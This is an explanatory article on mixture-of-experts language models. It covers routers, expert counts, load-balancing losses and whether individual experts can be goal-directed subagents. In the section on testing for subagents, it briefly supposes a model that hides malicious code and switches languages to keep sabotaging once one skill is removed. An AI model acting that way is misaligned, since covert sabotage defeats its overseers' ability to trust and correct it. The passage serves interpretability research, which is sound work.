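# Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models behave like specialized subagents?

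## How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small learned router that selects a few of them for each piece of input. This design lets engineers add parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network) without a proportional increase in the computation per word, and many of the largest open language models use it. The largest model in DeepSeek's V4 series (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them for each word or word fragment.

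The terms "expert" and "router" suggest a team of specialists and a person who assigns their work, and some writers have compared a model's experts to agents inside one mind. How far that comparison holds depends on details of the mechanism, such as what an expert receives, what it returns, and how many experts help process a single sentence.

### The network around the experts

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of text such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) gives a vocabulary size of 32,000 for Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives 201,088 for OpenAI's two open models. A model writes by producing one token, appending it to the text and running again to produce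 the next.

The model represents each token as a vector called the hidden state, which is a list of a few thousand numbers (4,096 in Mixtral, 2,880 in the gpt-oss models). The initial vector comes from a lookup table and is the same for every occurrence of the token. Each layer then revises it. By the last layer, it contains enough information about the context for the model to predict the next token.

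Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention comes first: for each token it computes a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it, which is how the hidden state for "bank" comes to differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Information moves between positions in the text only at this step. The feed-forward block comes second and works on each position separately, taking in one vector and returning another of the same length. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing $h$ for a token's hidden state as it enters the layer:

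$$u = h + \text{Attention}(h,\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad h' = u + \text{FFN}(u)$$

In every layer, the attention step and the feed-forward block each take the hidden state as input and add their output to it rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because each output is added, the sum that layer 30 receives still includes what layer 3 contributed.

A feed-forward block consists of neurons, usually thousands of them. A neuron multiplies the hidden state, entry by entry, with its own list of weights and adds up the products, which gives a large number when the two lists point in a similar direction. It passes that number through a simple nonlinear function, and the result sets how strongly the neuron adds one fixed vector of its own to the block's output. Recent models use a gated version in which each neuron has two lists of input weights and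 multiplies the two results together. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, write it like this:

$$E(x) = W^{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W^{\text{gate}}x)\odot W^{\text{up}}x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each row of the gate and up matrices belongs to one neuron. The $E$ on the left stands for "expert", which is a feed-forward block. An expert has no attention of its own, so any information it receives about the rest of the text must already be in the single vector $x$.

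### Scores, selection and the weighted sum

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention alone and puts $N$ feed-forward blocks where there used to be one. They all have the same shape and each has its own weights. The router, in most open models, is a single matrix $W$ with one row per expert. It turns the hidden state $x$ into $N$ scores:

$$s = Wx$$

The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call that set $T$. The softmax function converts their scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of what those experts return:

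$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

The layer adds $y$ to the residual stream, just as an ordinary feed-forward block adds its output. It saves computation because the other $N-k$ experts do not run.

Here is one token worked by hand, in a layer with four experts and $k=2$.

| Expert | Score $s_i$ | $e^{s_i}$ | Softmax over all four | Weight after top-2 |
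|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | does not run |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | does not run |

In a simplified example, the hidden state is just two numbers, (1.0, 3.0), expert 1 returns (0.5, −1.0), and expert 2 returns (2.0, 1.0). Weighting the experts' outputs by 0.73 and 0.27 and adding them gives about (0.90, −0.46). Adding this to the residual stream changes it from (1.0, 3.0) to (1.90, 2.54). The next layer receives only those last two numbers, with no record of which expert supplied which part.

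If the same word appears later in a different sentence, its hidden state might differ just enough that expert 3 scores 1.1 while the other scores stay the same. Expert 3 then replaces expert 2, and the weights become 0.71 and 0.29. Expert 2's weight drops from more than a quarter to zero, although its own score did not change. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) called these abrupt jumps theoretically scary but said they had not yet caused trouble in practice. Most later mixture-of-experts layers follow the version in that paper.

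Models calculate the weights differently. Mixtral and the gpt-oss models apply the softmax only to the selected scores, as above. OLMoE, a fully open model mainly from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the softmax to the scores of all the experts and leaves the selected weights unchanged, according to the formula in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). For the worked token, this would give weights of 0.64 and 0.23, so the output would point in the same direction but be 13 percent smaller. Other designers rescale the selected weights because, when the scores are nearly equal across many experts, the selected few hold only a small share of the total and the layer's output would shrink needlessly, as ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts*. DeepSeek has changed its scoring function more than once. Many models also include a mechanism to prevent a few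 experts from receiving all the tokens.

The router is tiny. In gpt-oss-20b, it has 32 rows of 2,880 weights per layer, or about 92,000 numbers, in a model with 20.9 billion parameters. It scores a layer's experts with a single matrix multiplication before any of them has run, so the scores can't depend on what those experts would return.

### A new choice for every token in every layer

The model repeats this procedure for each token in every layer, and each layer has its own router. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects 8 experts per layer for each token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Each token therefore passes through $48 \times 8 = 384$ experts, and a 500-token answer requires 192,000 expert calls. The model has 6,144 experts in total, so if usage were even, each would run about 31 times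 during that answer.

The number of ways to select 8 experts from 128 is about 1.43 trillion, and that is for one token in one layer.

Expert 5 of layer 3 has no special connection to expert 5 of layer 4. They have separate weights and separate routers, and the numbering is arbitrary. If you reorder the 128 experts of layer 4 and reorder the rows of that layer's router to match, the model computes exactly the same thing. A phrase like "the model's fifth expert" therefore doesn't identify an expert unless it also names a layer. The architecture does not group experts across layers. If some experts in different layers do work together, researchers have to discover that from the trained weights.

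An expert's weights stay fixed while the model is in use, and it keeps no record of the tokens it has processed. A conversation's continuity comes from the text so far and from the information that attention carries forward from earlier positions. Jiang and colleagues describe a set-up that spreads the experts over several processors. The system sends each token's vector to the processor that holds its selected expert, then returns the result to the token's place in the text. Since servers handle many requests at once, an expert may process tokens from a contract, a poem and a Python script in a single step.

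### Many small experts, and shared ones

Early mixture-of-experts transformers had a few large experts per layer, typically 8 or 16, and sent each token to one or two of them. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) raised two objections to this design in *DeepSeekMoE*. With so few experts, each one will receive tokens that need unrelated kinds of knowledge, and it has to store all of that knowledge in the same weights. And since every token needs some common knowledge, such as basic grammar, many experts will learn the same things.

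They addressed the first problem by splitting each expert into $m$ smaller ones, each with $1/m$ of the neurons, and selecting $m$ times as many. A feed-forward block divides easily this way because it is a sum over its neurons. The parameter count and the computation stay the same, but the number of possible combinations grows. For example, selecting two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and selecting eight of the resulting 64 allows 4,426,165,368. People in the field call the smaller experts fine-grained experts.

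For the second problem they set aside a few shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router's scores, in the hope that common knowledge would collect there. The experts that still depend on the router then go by the name of routed experts, and the layer's output becomes

$$y = \sum_{i\in\text{shared}} E_i(x) + \sum_{i\in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

A shared expert is thus an ordinary feed-forward block under another name, working alongside a set of optional ones.

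Experiments have supported the use of small experts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained otherwise matched models and found that going from 8 experts with one active to 32 with four active improved scores on two standard benchmarks by around 10 percent. Going to 64 experts with eight active added only another 1 to 2 percent.

Shared experts have had a more mixed reception. Dai and colleagues reported a benefit. Muennighoff and colleagues tried replacing one of four active routed experts with a shared one and got slightly worse results, which they attribute to the loss of nearly 90 percent of the possible expert combinations (from 35,960 to 4,495). The Qwen team used shared experts in an earlier generation and dropped them for Qwen3. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that a shared expert brought no measurable gain in quality at Mellum 2's scale and slowed the model down. DeepSeek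 has kept them in V4. These teams were tuning models of different sizes for quality and speed, and their results do not settle whether common knowledge collects in a shared expert.

### What current models look like

The table gives the layout of five models. The first four are open models that later studies of experts use repeatedly. The fifth, a research model from *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), shows how far the trend towards many small experts has gone. The layer count for OLMoE and the parameter counts for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from the models' developers, and the last column is calculated from the figures in the table.

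| Model | Layers with experts | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Parameters, total / active | Possible selections per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 47B / 13B | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 6.9B / 1.3B | 4.4 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 20.9B / 3.6B | 35,960 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 30.5B / 3.3B | 1.43 trillion |
| Research model (2026) | 48 | 256 | 6, plus 1 shared | 7.5B / 0.5B | 369 billion |

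Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters and 256 experts, which are feed-forward blocks arranged eight to a layer across 32 layers. Its name has misled many people because it suggests eight separate models of 7 billion parameters each, which would total 56 billion. The actual total is lower because the experts share the attention weights and everything else outside the feed-forward blocks. Each expert has 14,336 neurons and about 176 million parameters, and none could produce even one token alone. An OLMoE expert is much smaller, with 1,024 neurons.

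Experts hold most of the model's stored weights, but every token still goes through all of the attention. In gpt-oss-20b, the feed-forward part of the layers accounts for 19.1 of the 20.9 billion parameters, and attention accounts for 0.64 billion.

DeepSeek's V4 models are among the largest open ones of 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion with 13 billion active. Both use less than 5 percent of their parameters on a given token, while Mixtral uses more than a quarter. Both combine fine-grained routed experts with shared ones. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that V4-Flash has 43 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. V4-Flash also keeps four parallel residual streams instead of the usual one, but each layer mixes them into a single vector before its experts receive any input.

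DeepSeek's V4 models use a fixed hash function instead of a learned router in their first few layers. The function maps each token's number in the vocabulary to a set of experts, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in those layers whatever the sentence. DeepSeek used this design in one of the strongest open models of its year, which counts against the idea that selecting an expert always involves some judgement about the text.

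Mellum 2's developers set a speed target and found that the model could have up to about 15 billion parameters and still meet it. The model ran roughly 1.5 times faster with two active experts per token than with eight, but quality fell substantially, so they chose eight. Every feed-forward block in the finished model is a mixture-of-experts layer.

### Where the word "expert" comes from

The term "expert" is older than mixture-of-experts language models, and it once described something much closer to a specialist. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues worked with systems of several complete networks plus a gating network, the precursor of the router. Every expert received the same input and produced a full answer to the task, and the gating network assigned each expert a probability.

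Their main concern was how to score the system's mistakes in training. Let $d$ be the correct output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ its probability. Earlier systems had blended the outputs first and then measured the error of the blend:

$$E = \Big\lVert d - \sum_i p_i\,o_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Under this rule each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, so they become entangled, and many of them take part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues proposed measuring each expert's error separately and then averaging:

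$$E = \sum_i p_i\,\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

Now each expert has to get the whole answer right by itself. One that does better than the average on a training case gains probability for that case, and one that does worse loses it. In this sense the networks competed for training cases. (For the experiments they used a logarithmic variant of the second formula, which worked better.)

They tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with two acoustic frequencies as the input. Each expert could separate the vowels only with a single straight line. One expert typically learned to separate the first pair of similar vowels, while one or two others handled the second pair. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with almost no chance of being selected. The mixtures matched the accuracy of ordinary networks after about half as many passes through the data.

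Twenty-six years later, Shazeer and colleagues, with Geoffrey Hinton again among the authors, put the experts inside a larger network. They note that in most earlier work the mixture had been the whole model, and they credit a 2013 paper by Eigen and colleagues with first using such mixtures as components of a deeper network. Their layer sat between two layers of an older type of language model, ran once for every position in the text, and was trained together with the rest of the network. To increase the model's capacity, they raised the number of available experts to 4,096, with four active per position and about a million parameters in each. This cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 24 percent at roughly constant computation. Their largest models reached 137 billion parameters.

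Language models kept the name "expert", but much of the original reason for it no longer applies. Each expert in the 1991 paper identified vowels, so anyone could check its answers. An expert in the middle of a language model outputs a vector for later layers to process, and there is no correct vector to compare it with. The selected experts' outputs are also added together before any error is measured, which is closer to the blending that the 1991 paper set out to replace than to the competition it proposed.

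Some writers still use "expert" in its older sense, sometimes in the same document as the newer one. After V4's initial training, DeepSeek made separate versions of the model for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then trained one unified model to imitate them all. Its report also calls these versions experts. Each is an entire network with a subject DeepSeek chose, and nothing in the procedure ties it to a particular feed-forward block in the finished model.

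## What would count as a subagent

A part of a system is a subagent if it has its own goals, which can differ from those of the whole, and if these goals explain its behaviour better than a simpler account would. For example, a department that protects its budget even when this hurts the company is a subagent. The architecture of a mixture-of-experts layer can't show whether an expert is a subagent, because the architecture stays the same whatever the trained weights do.

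### Minsky's agents

People who compare experts to agents are often thinking of *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky describes a mind as a crowd of small processes. In one online discussion, a proponent of the comparison wrote that Minsky's agents closely resemble a model's experts, arguing that a brain and a model each take themselves for a single process but are really many. The proponent suggested that if developers told a model which expert wrote each passage, the model could learn what mistakes each expert makes.

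Because many experts contribute to every word, the proponent suggested crediting each paragraph to the expert with the most control over it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 100-token paragraph takes 38,400 expert calls, so the leading expert's share would probably be tiny. Another participant replied that an expert performs a single step of computation, which is too little to do much meaningful work. The proponent then withdrew the idea.

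Experts may still resemble Minsky's agents. According to the book's *Prologue*, each agent can only do "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all", and intelligence appears when many of them work together. Such an agent is similar in scale to a subroutine in a computer program. An expert could fit that description perfectly without having any goals.

### Are minds made of agents?

The more general dispute is whether it helps to describe a mind as a composite of agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, and suggests thinking of a trained AI as containing "smaller AIs", such as one that tracks helpfulness to the user and another that tracks harmlessness. A commenter replied that this is a very poor model of even a single human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists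 than with neuroscientists. The commenter expects the components of future AI agents to differ in capabilities and tendencies, but neither difference makes a component an agent.

Kulveit does not tie the smaller AIs to particular weights, so the claim could be true of whole models even if every expert were an ordinary component.

It is also too easy to find a composite description that fits. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next token. They combine agents by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a weight $\beta_i$, and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

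$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents, from two upwards. Suppose a model answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Two equally weighted subagents with probabilities (0.67, 0.20, 0.13) and (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) reproduce it exactly. The first leans towards "yes" and the second towards "no", but infinitely many other pairs give the same result, including pairs that disagree about "maybe" instead. The model's output can't show which pair is right, so it isn't evidence of an inner conflict between "yes" and "no". Lee and colleagues caution that the components in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona.

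To claim that an expert is a subagent, one has to identify particular weights and show that they do something a goal would explain.

### How to recognise an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging such claims by how well they predict behavior. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means attributing beliefs and desires to it and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything predictable in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", so an expert's small size does not in itself rule it out. But there are often simpler ways to predict what a system will do. Dennett's design stance predicts a system's behavior from what it is built to do. If "this expert helps complete the names of cities" already predicts when an expert runs and what it adds, attributing a desire to complete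 them does not improve the prediction.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat alone is not an agent either, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before. Its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, though, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

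A trained expert is much like the thermostat. Different training would have produced a different expert, but that is true of every weight in the model. To count as an agent when considered apart from its training process, the expert would have to respond differently when its input hidden state indicates that the effects of an action have changed.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random:

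$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\pi^*}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi^*(D\mid \text{what the system observes}) - \log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the choice, $n$ is the number of options, and $\pi^*$ ranges over the predictions that the goal implies at each level of competence. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 and random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

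The goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Given a flexible enough set of candidate goals, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. The same goes for an expert and its output vector. Any goal worth testing must concern an outcome further downstream, such as whether the finished answer helps a user carry out an attack.

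### Five tests

These ideas suggest five tests for an expert or any other part of a model.

1. The part has an aim distinct from the whole's. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with an actor, which picks the action that a critic rates highest, and a critic, which tries to make its ratings match the actual reward. Their method finds two agents because the two parts optimise different quantities. In another example, where two decisions serve the same quantity, it finds one. All of a model's experts learn from one training loss, which makes separate aims less likely but doesn't exclude them.

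2. It pursues that aim by different means in different contexts. Suppose someone credits an expert with the aim of preventing harm. When a user asks for help with a poisoning, the expert should push the model towards refusing. When a user asks how to treat a poisoned child, it should push towards answering. An expert that simply makes refusals more likely would do the same thing in both cases, and it would need no aim to do it.

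3. It keeps information over time, or recovers it. Pursuing an aim through several steps requires some way of registering what has already happened. The aim can still be short-lived. Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018): a person writing a post just tries to write a good post, usually without thinking about how it serves their larger goals. An aim that lasted only for one answer would be enough.

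4. It affects which behaviour wins. In a case where the model might either refuse or comply, changing the part's contribution should change how often it refuses. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it has no way to influence.

5. Removing it removes the aim and not only a skill. If a model that hides malicious code in Python loses its ability to write Python, the sabotage will stop. If it then hides the code in JavaScript instead, the aim survived and the researchers removed only a skill.

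Some of these tests are easier to pass than others. Almost any useful component can affect which of several competing behaviours the model produces, even one that only recognises a topic. Using varied means to reach an aim is much stronger evidence of a subagent, especially if the rest of the model does not share that aim.

### Four descriptions of an expert

An expert could plausibly be described in at least four ways. It might process certain tokens, perform a narrow operation on the text, or specialize in a domain (a broad subject or kind of text, such as law or code). The most ambitious description is that it has a goal. Each description predicts different results from three kinds of study. Researchers can count which tokens the router sends to an expert, mask the expert (prevent it from running) and see how the model's behavior changes, or keep a word fixed and change the context around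 it.

| Description | Routing counts | Masking | Change of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token processor | High for certain tokens in every subject | Errors around those tokens in every subject | The same word keeps the same expert |
| Performer of a narrow operation | High wherever the text needs the operation, such as closing a bracket | That operation gets worse in every subject | Selection changes when the operation changes, even if the word and the subject don't |
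| Domain specialist | High throughout one domain, even on common words | Performance falls in that domain and holds up elsewhere | The same word gets a different expert in a contract and in a recipe |
| Goal-holder | High where the aim is at stake, across subjects and wordings | The model stops pursuing the aim but keeps the skills it used | The expert's effect reverses when the same aim calls for the opposite action |

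The hash-routed layers of DeepSeek's V4 models fit the token-processor row by design. In layers with learned routers, different experts in the same model may fit different rows, and a single expert may fit two rows moderately well.

Routing counts alone cannot show whether an expert has a goal. An expert that runs mostly on requests about nerve agents might supply chemistry, recognise danger or push for refusal, and its counts could look the same in all three cases. Masking the expert helps, but the result can mislead. If refusals stop, the expert may have carried the aim of refusing or only the information that the request was dangerous. A researcher could check by stating the danger in the prompt, with the expert still masked, and seeing whether the refusals return.

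A null result from masking is ambiguous too. When a researcher masks one of the eight selected experts, the router can select the ninth-ranked expert instead. If that expert does nearly the same thing, the behaviour will persist even though the masked expert normally helps to produce it.

### What an expert can carry from one token to the next

If tokens were spread evenly across experts, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would run for one token in 16, or about 31 tokens of a 500-token answer. If each selection were also independent, an expert would not run at all in a little over a quarter of 20-token sentences. Real routing is neither even nor independent, and an expert that matched the subject of the answer could run much more often.

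The expert keeps no memory between those calls, so the rest of the network has to carry any continuity, and the order of operations in a transformer limits this. Suppose an expert in layer 20 runs at token 100 and again at token 116. At token 116, attention in layer 20 reads the hidden states that entered layer 20 at earlier positions. The state from token 100 includes everything layers 1 to 19 contributed, but not what the expert added, because the expert ran later in the layer. The expert's output can reach layer 21 and above at later tokens, but never layer 20.

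An expert's output can affect that expert's later inputs only through the text the model writes. The output influences which token the model writes next, and that token then enters the network at the first layer. This channel is narrow, because a token from the gpt-oss vocabulary carries at most 17.6 bits of information, and in gpt-oss-20b another 95 expert calls at the same position can influence which token it is. While a model is only reading a prompt, the channel is unavailable because the next token is already fixed.

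An expert can't store information that only it can access later. It can still recover information that lower layers extract from the text, such as the user's request for a sonnet, and this is enough to meet a weak version of the persistence test.

The whole model also has frozen weights and depends on the text, but it includes the attention steps and lower layers that process the text and extract what matters in it. An expert receives the result as one vector. If it resumes an aim at token 116 because that vector indicates that the model is in the middle of refusing, then the hidden state carried the aim between the two calls, and a different expert that received the same vector might continue it just as well.

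### A set of experts, or a path through the layers

Minsky called a group of parts an agency. The *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind* defines it as an assembly of parts considered by "what it can accomplish as a unit", whatever each part does by itself. A set of experts spread over many layers is a better candidate for a subagent than any one of its members, mainly because most of the limits on persistence don't apply to it. Ten experts from each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B would make a set of 480, and under even load about 30 of them would run for every token. A member in layer 20 could also add information to the hidden state at one token, and attention could make that information available to a member in layer 30 at a later token.

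A path, meaning the full list of experts that a token passes through, is a worse candidate for a subagent. The number of possible paths through Qwen3-30B-A3B has 584 digits, so two tokens will hardly ever share exactly the same one. A path also ends when its token reaches the last layer, and the next token gets a new one. A claim that a path has an aim would have to be about a group of overlapping paths, and the experts common to that group are just a set of experts again.

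A group whose members each have goals may not have a goal of its own. A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* illustrated this with two players who each flip a coin in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Flipping makes sense for a player who expects the opponent to anticipate any fixed move. But no single set of beliefs and preferences makes two coin flips the uniquely best joint choice, since a random mixture of results can't be better than the best result in it. Experts could also show the reverse pattern, in which the set has a goal that no single expert has. A researcher who tested the experts one at a time would miss that goal.

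Looking at sets of experts brings back the problem of descriptions that fit too easily. There are far more possible sets than experts, so a researcher who searches enough of them will find one whose activity happens to track refusals, flattery or almost anything else. The researcher can guard against this by choosing the set on one collection of texts and testing it on new ones, including texts where the supposed aim calls for a different action.

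## What training rewards: load balancing and the router's gradients

The experts in a layer begin training with random weights and no specialty. Training adjusts every weight in the model to reduce a single number, the prediction loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. For each weight, the training software computes a gradient (the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly) and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The experts come to differ because they receive different tokens, not because the procedure assigns law to one and code to another. Developers add rules that limit how unevenly the router can distribute tokens.

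### Routing collapse

Take again the token that used expert 1 with a weight of 0.73 and expert 2 with a weight of 0.27. Let $a_i$ be the rate at which the loss would change if expert $i$'s output counted for more, so a negative $a_i$ means that the expert is helping. Applied to the selected experts, the softmax gradient in Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, gives each score $s_i$ the gradient

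$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = g_i\Big(a_i - \sum_{j\in T} g_j\,a_j\Big)$$

If $a_1 = -0.4$ and $a_2 = 0.1$, the weighted average is about −0.27, and the gradients are −0.10 for expert 1 and +0.10 for expert 2. The update raises expert 1's score and lowers expert 2's by the same amount. The router learns from a comparison between the selected experts on one token. If the layer selected only one expert, this softmax would always give it a weight of 1, and there would be nothing to compare. This is consistent with Shazeer and colleagues' remark that the weights pass a gradient to the router when $k$ is greater than one.

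The selected experts also learn from the token. Each receives the same gradient vector multiplied by its own weight, so expert 1's correction is 2.7 times as large as expert 2's. Experts that did not run receive no correction.

These two effects reinforce each other. An expert that happens to receive slightly more tokens early on improves faster, so its scores rise and it receives still more tokens. Researchers call the end state routing collapse.

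Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained small OLMoE-style models with no balancing rule to see how uneven the load would become. In one run, with a single random seed, the model had 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. They trained it on seven kinds of text and switched to code alone halfway through. By the end, 24 percent of the experts were receiving less than a hundredth of an even share of tokens, and more than half were receiving less than a quarter of one. The busiest expert in each layer averaged 7.1 times an even share, close to the maximum of eight times, which would mean running for every token. The model still predicted code about as well as the balanced models did (a perplexity of 3.23, against 3.21 or 3.22), so at this small scale the idle experts mostly just wasted parameters.

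An expert that has fallen out of use is hard to bring back. The factor $g_i$ in the formula makes the gradient tiny when the expert's probability is tiny, however useful the expert would be. For two experts, Xu and colleagues prove that when the less-used one has a steady advantage, its recovery time grows in inverse proportion to its starting probability. An expert that starts at 0.1 percent therefore needs about ten times as long as one that starts at 1 percent. Top-k selection makes recovery harder still, because an expert below the cut-off may get no gradient from the prediction loss.

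Collapse is not inevitable, though. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) reports an imbalance of only around 10 percent in two models trained without a balancing loss. However, the paper describes their routing as essentially random, and routers that barely distinguish between experts give the feedback loop little to amplify.

Developers also want balance because large models spread their experts over many processors, and a training step can't finish until the busiest processor has finished. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoE Routing Testbed* that preventing dead experts only requires every expert to get a meaningful amount of training over the whole run, while keeping processors busy requires a nearly even load at every small step. Developers have often used one rule for both purposes.

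### The auxiliary loss

The most common rule adds a penalty for uneven use to the prediction loss. *Switch Transformers* (2021) gave it its standard form, simplifying an earlier design by Shazeer and colleagues that used two separate penalties. For a batch of tokens (the set of training text that the software processes together) and $N$ experts, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

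Here $f_i$ is the fraction of selections that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that expert $i$ received when the softmax runs over all $N$ scores. Suppose a layer has four experts with $f = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$. The penalty is then

$$4 \times (0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.84$$

At perfect balance every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25, and the penalty is $4 \times 4 \times 0.0625 = 1$.

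The software multiplies the penalty by a small coefficient before adding it to the prediction loss. *Switch Transformers* tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the prediction loss. In the example, the imbalance therefore adds 0.0084 more to the total loss than perfect balance would.

A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the counts $f_i$ as they were, so the penalty can only act through the probabilities $P_i$. Hou and Yurtsever work out the resulting pressure on each score. For a token with probabilities $p$, the gradient on expert $k$'s score is proportional to

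$$p_k\Big(N f_k - \sum_i p_i\,N f_i\Big)$$

For a token whose probabilities match the average in the example, this comes to +0.58 for expert 1 and −0.29, −0.14 and −0.14 for the others. Training moves the scores the opposite way, so expert 1's score falls and the other three rise. This happens regardless of which experts processed the token and whether expert 1 was the right choice for it.

The load-balancing penalty encourages equal loads but doesn't enforce them, because the router's scores settle where the penalty's gradient cancels the gradient of the prediction loss. If the model predicts better with an uneven load, some imbalance will remain, and a larger penalty coefficient will reduce it but not remove it. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) used the standard penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 in a 1B model with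 27 experts per layer. On a set of Wikipedia documents, the experts' loads still had a standard deviation of 34 percent of the mean, though part of that may come from testing on text unlike the training data.

Stricter load balancing can hurt performance. Hou and Yurtsever trained the released OLMoE model further on code alone and raised the load-balancing coefficient from 0.01 to 4. The busiest expert's load fell from 443 percent above an even share to 23 percent above. Perplexity on code rose from 2.19 to 2.29, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 49 to 41 percent.

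### Bias balancing

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, removed the penalty from the loss. They give each expert an offset $b_i$, which starts at zero, and select the experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$. After each batch they count the tokens $c_i$ that each expert received and adjust:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\cdot\text{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

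where $\bar c$ is the average count and $u$ is a fixed step, usually 0.001. An expert with too many tokens loses 0.001 and an expert with too few gains 0.001.

Suppose that for some token an overused expert scores 0.60 and an underused one scores 0.55. Each update closes the gap by 0.002, so the two are level after 25 updates, and the next update sends the token to the underused expert. A token with a gap of 0.01 switches after about five updates, while one with a gap of 0.30 may never switch, because the loads may even out first. The rule therefore moves borderline tokens first and leaves the strongest matches in place.

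The offset affects only which experts are selected. The weights that multiply the experts' outputs still come from the original scores, and no balancing gradient reaches the router. The rule uses counts from earlier batches because counts from the current text would leak information about later tokens into the processing of earlier ones.

Wang, Gao and colleagues tested the offsets in 1B and 3B models. Perplexity was slightly better than with the auxiliary loss (9.50 against 9.56 in the 1B model, and 7.92 against 7.97 in the 3B model), and balance was much better. The busiest expert's excess load fell from 72 to 4 percent in the smaller model and from 52 to 4 percent in the larger. Adjusting the offsets in steps of 0.0001 corrected imbalances too slowly early in training, and steps of 0.01 made the offsets swing back and forth later.

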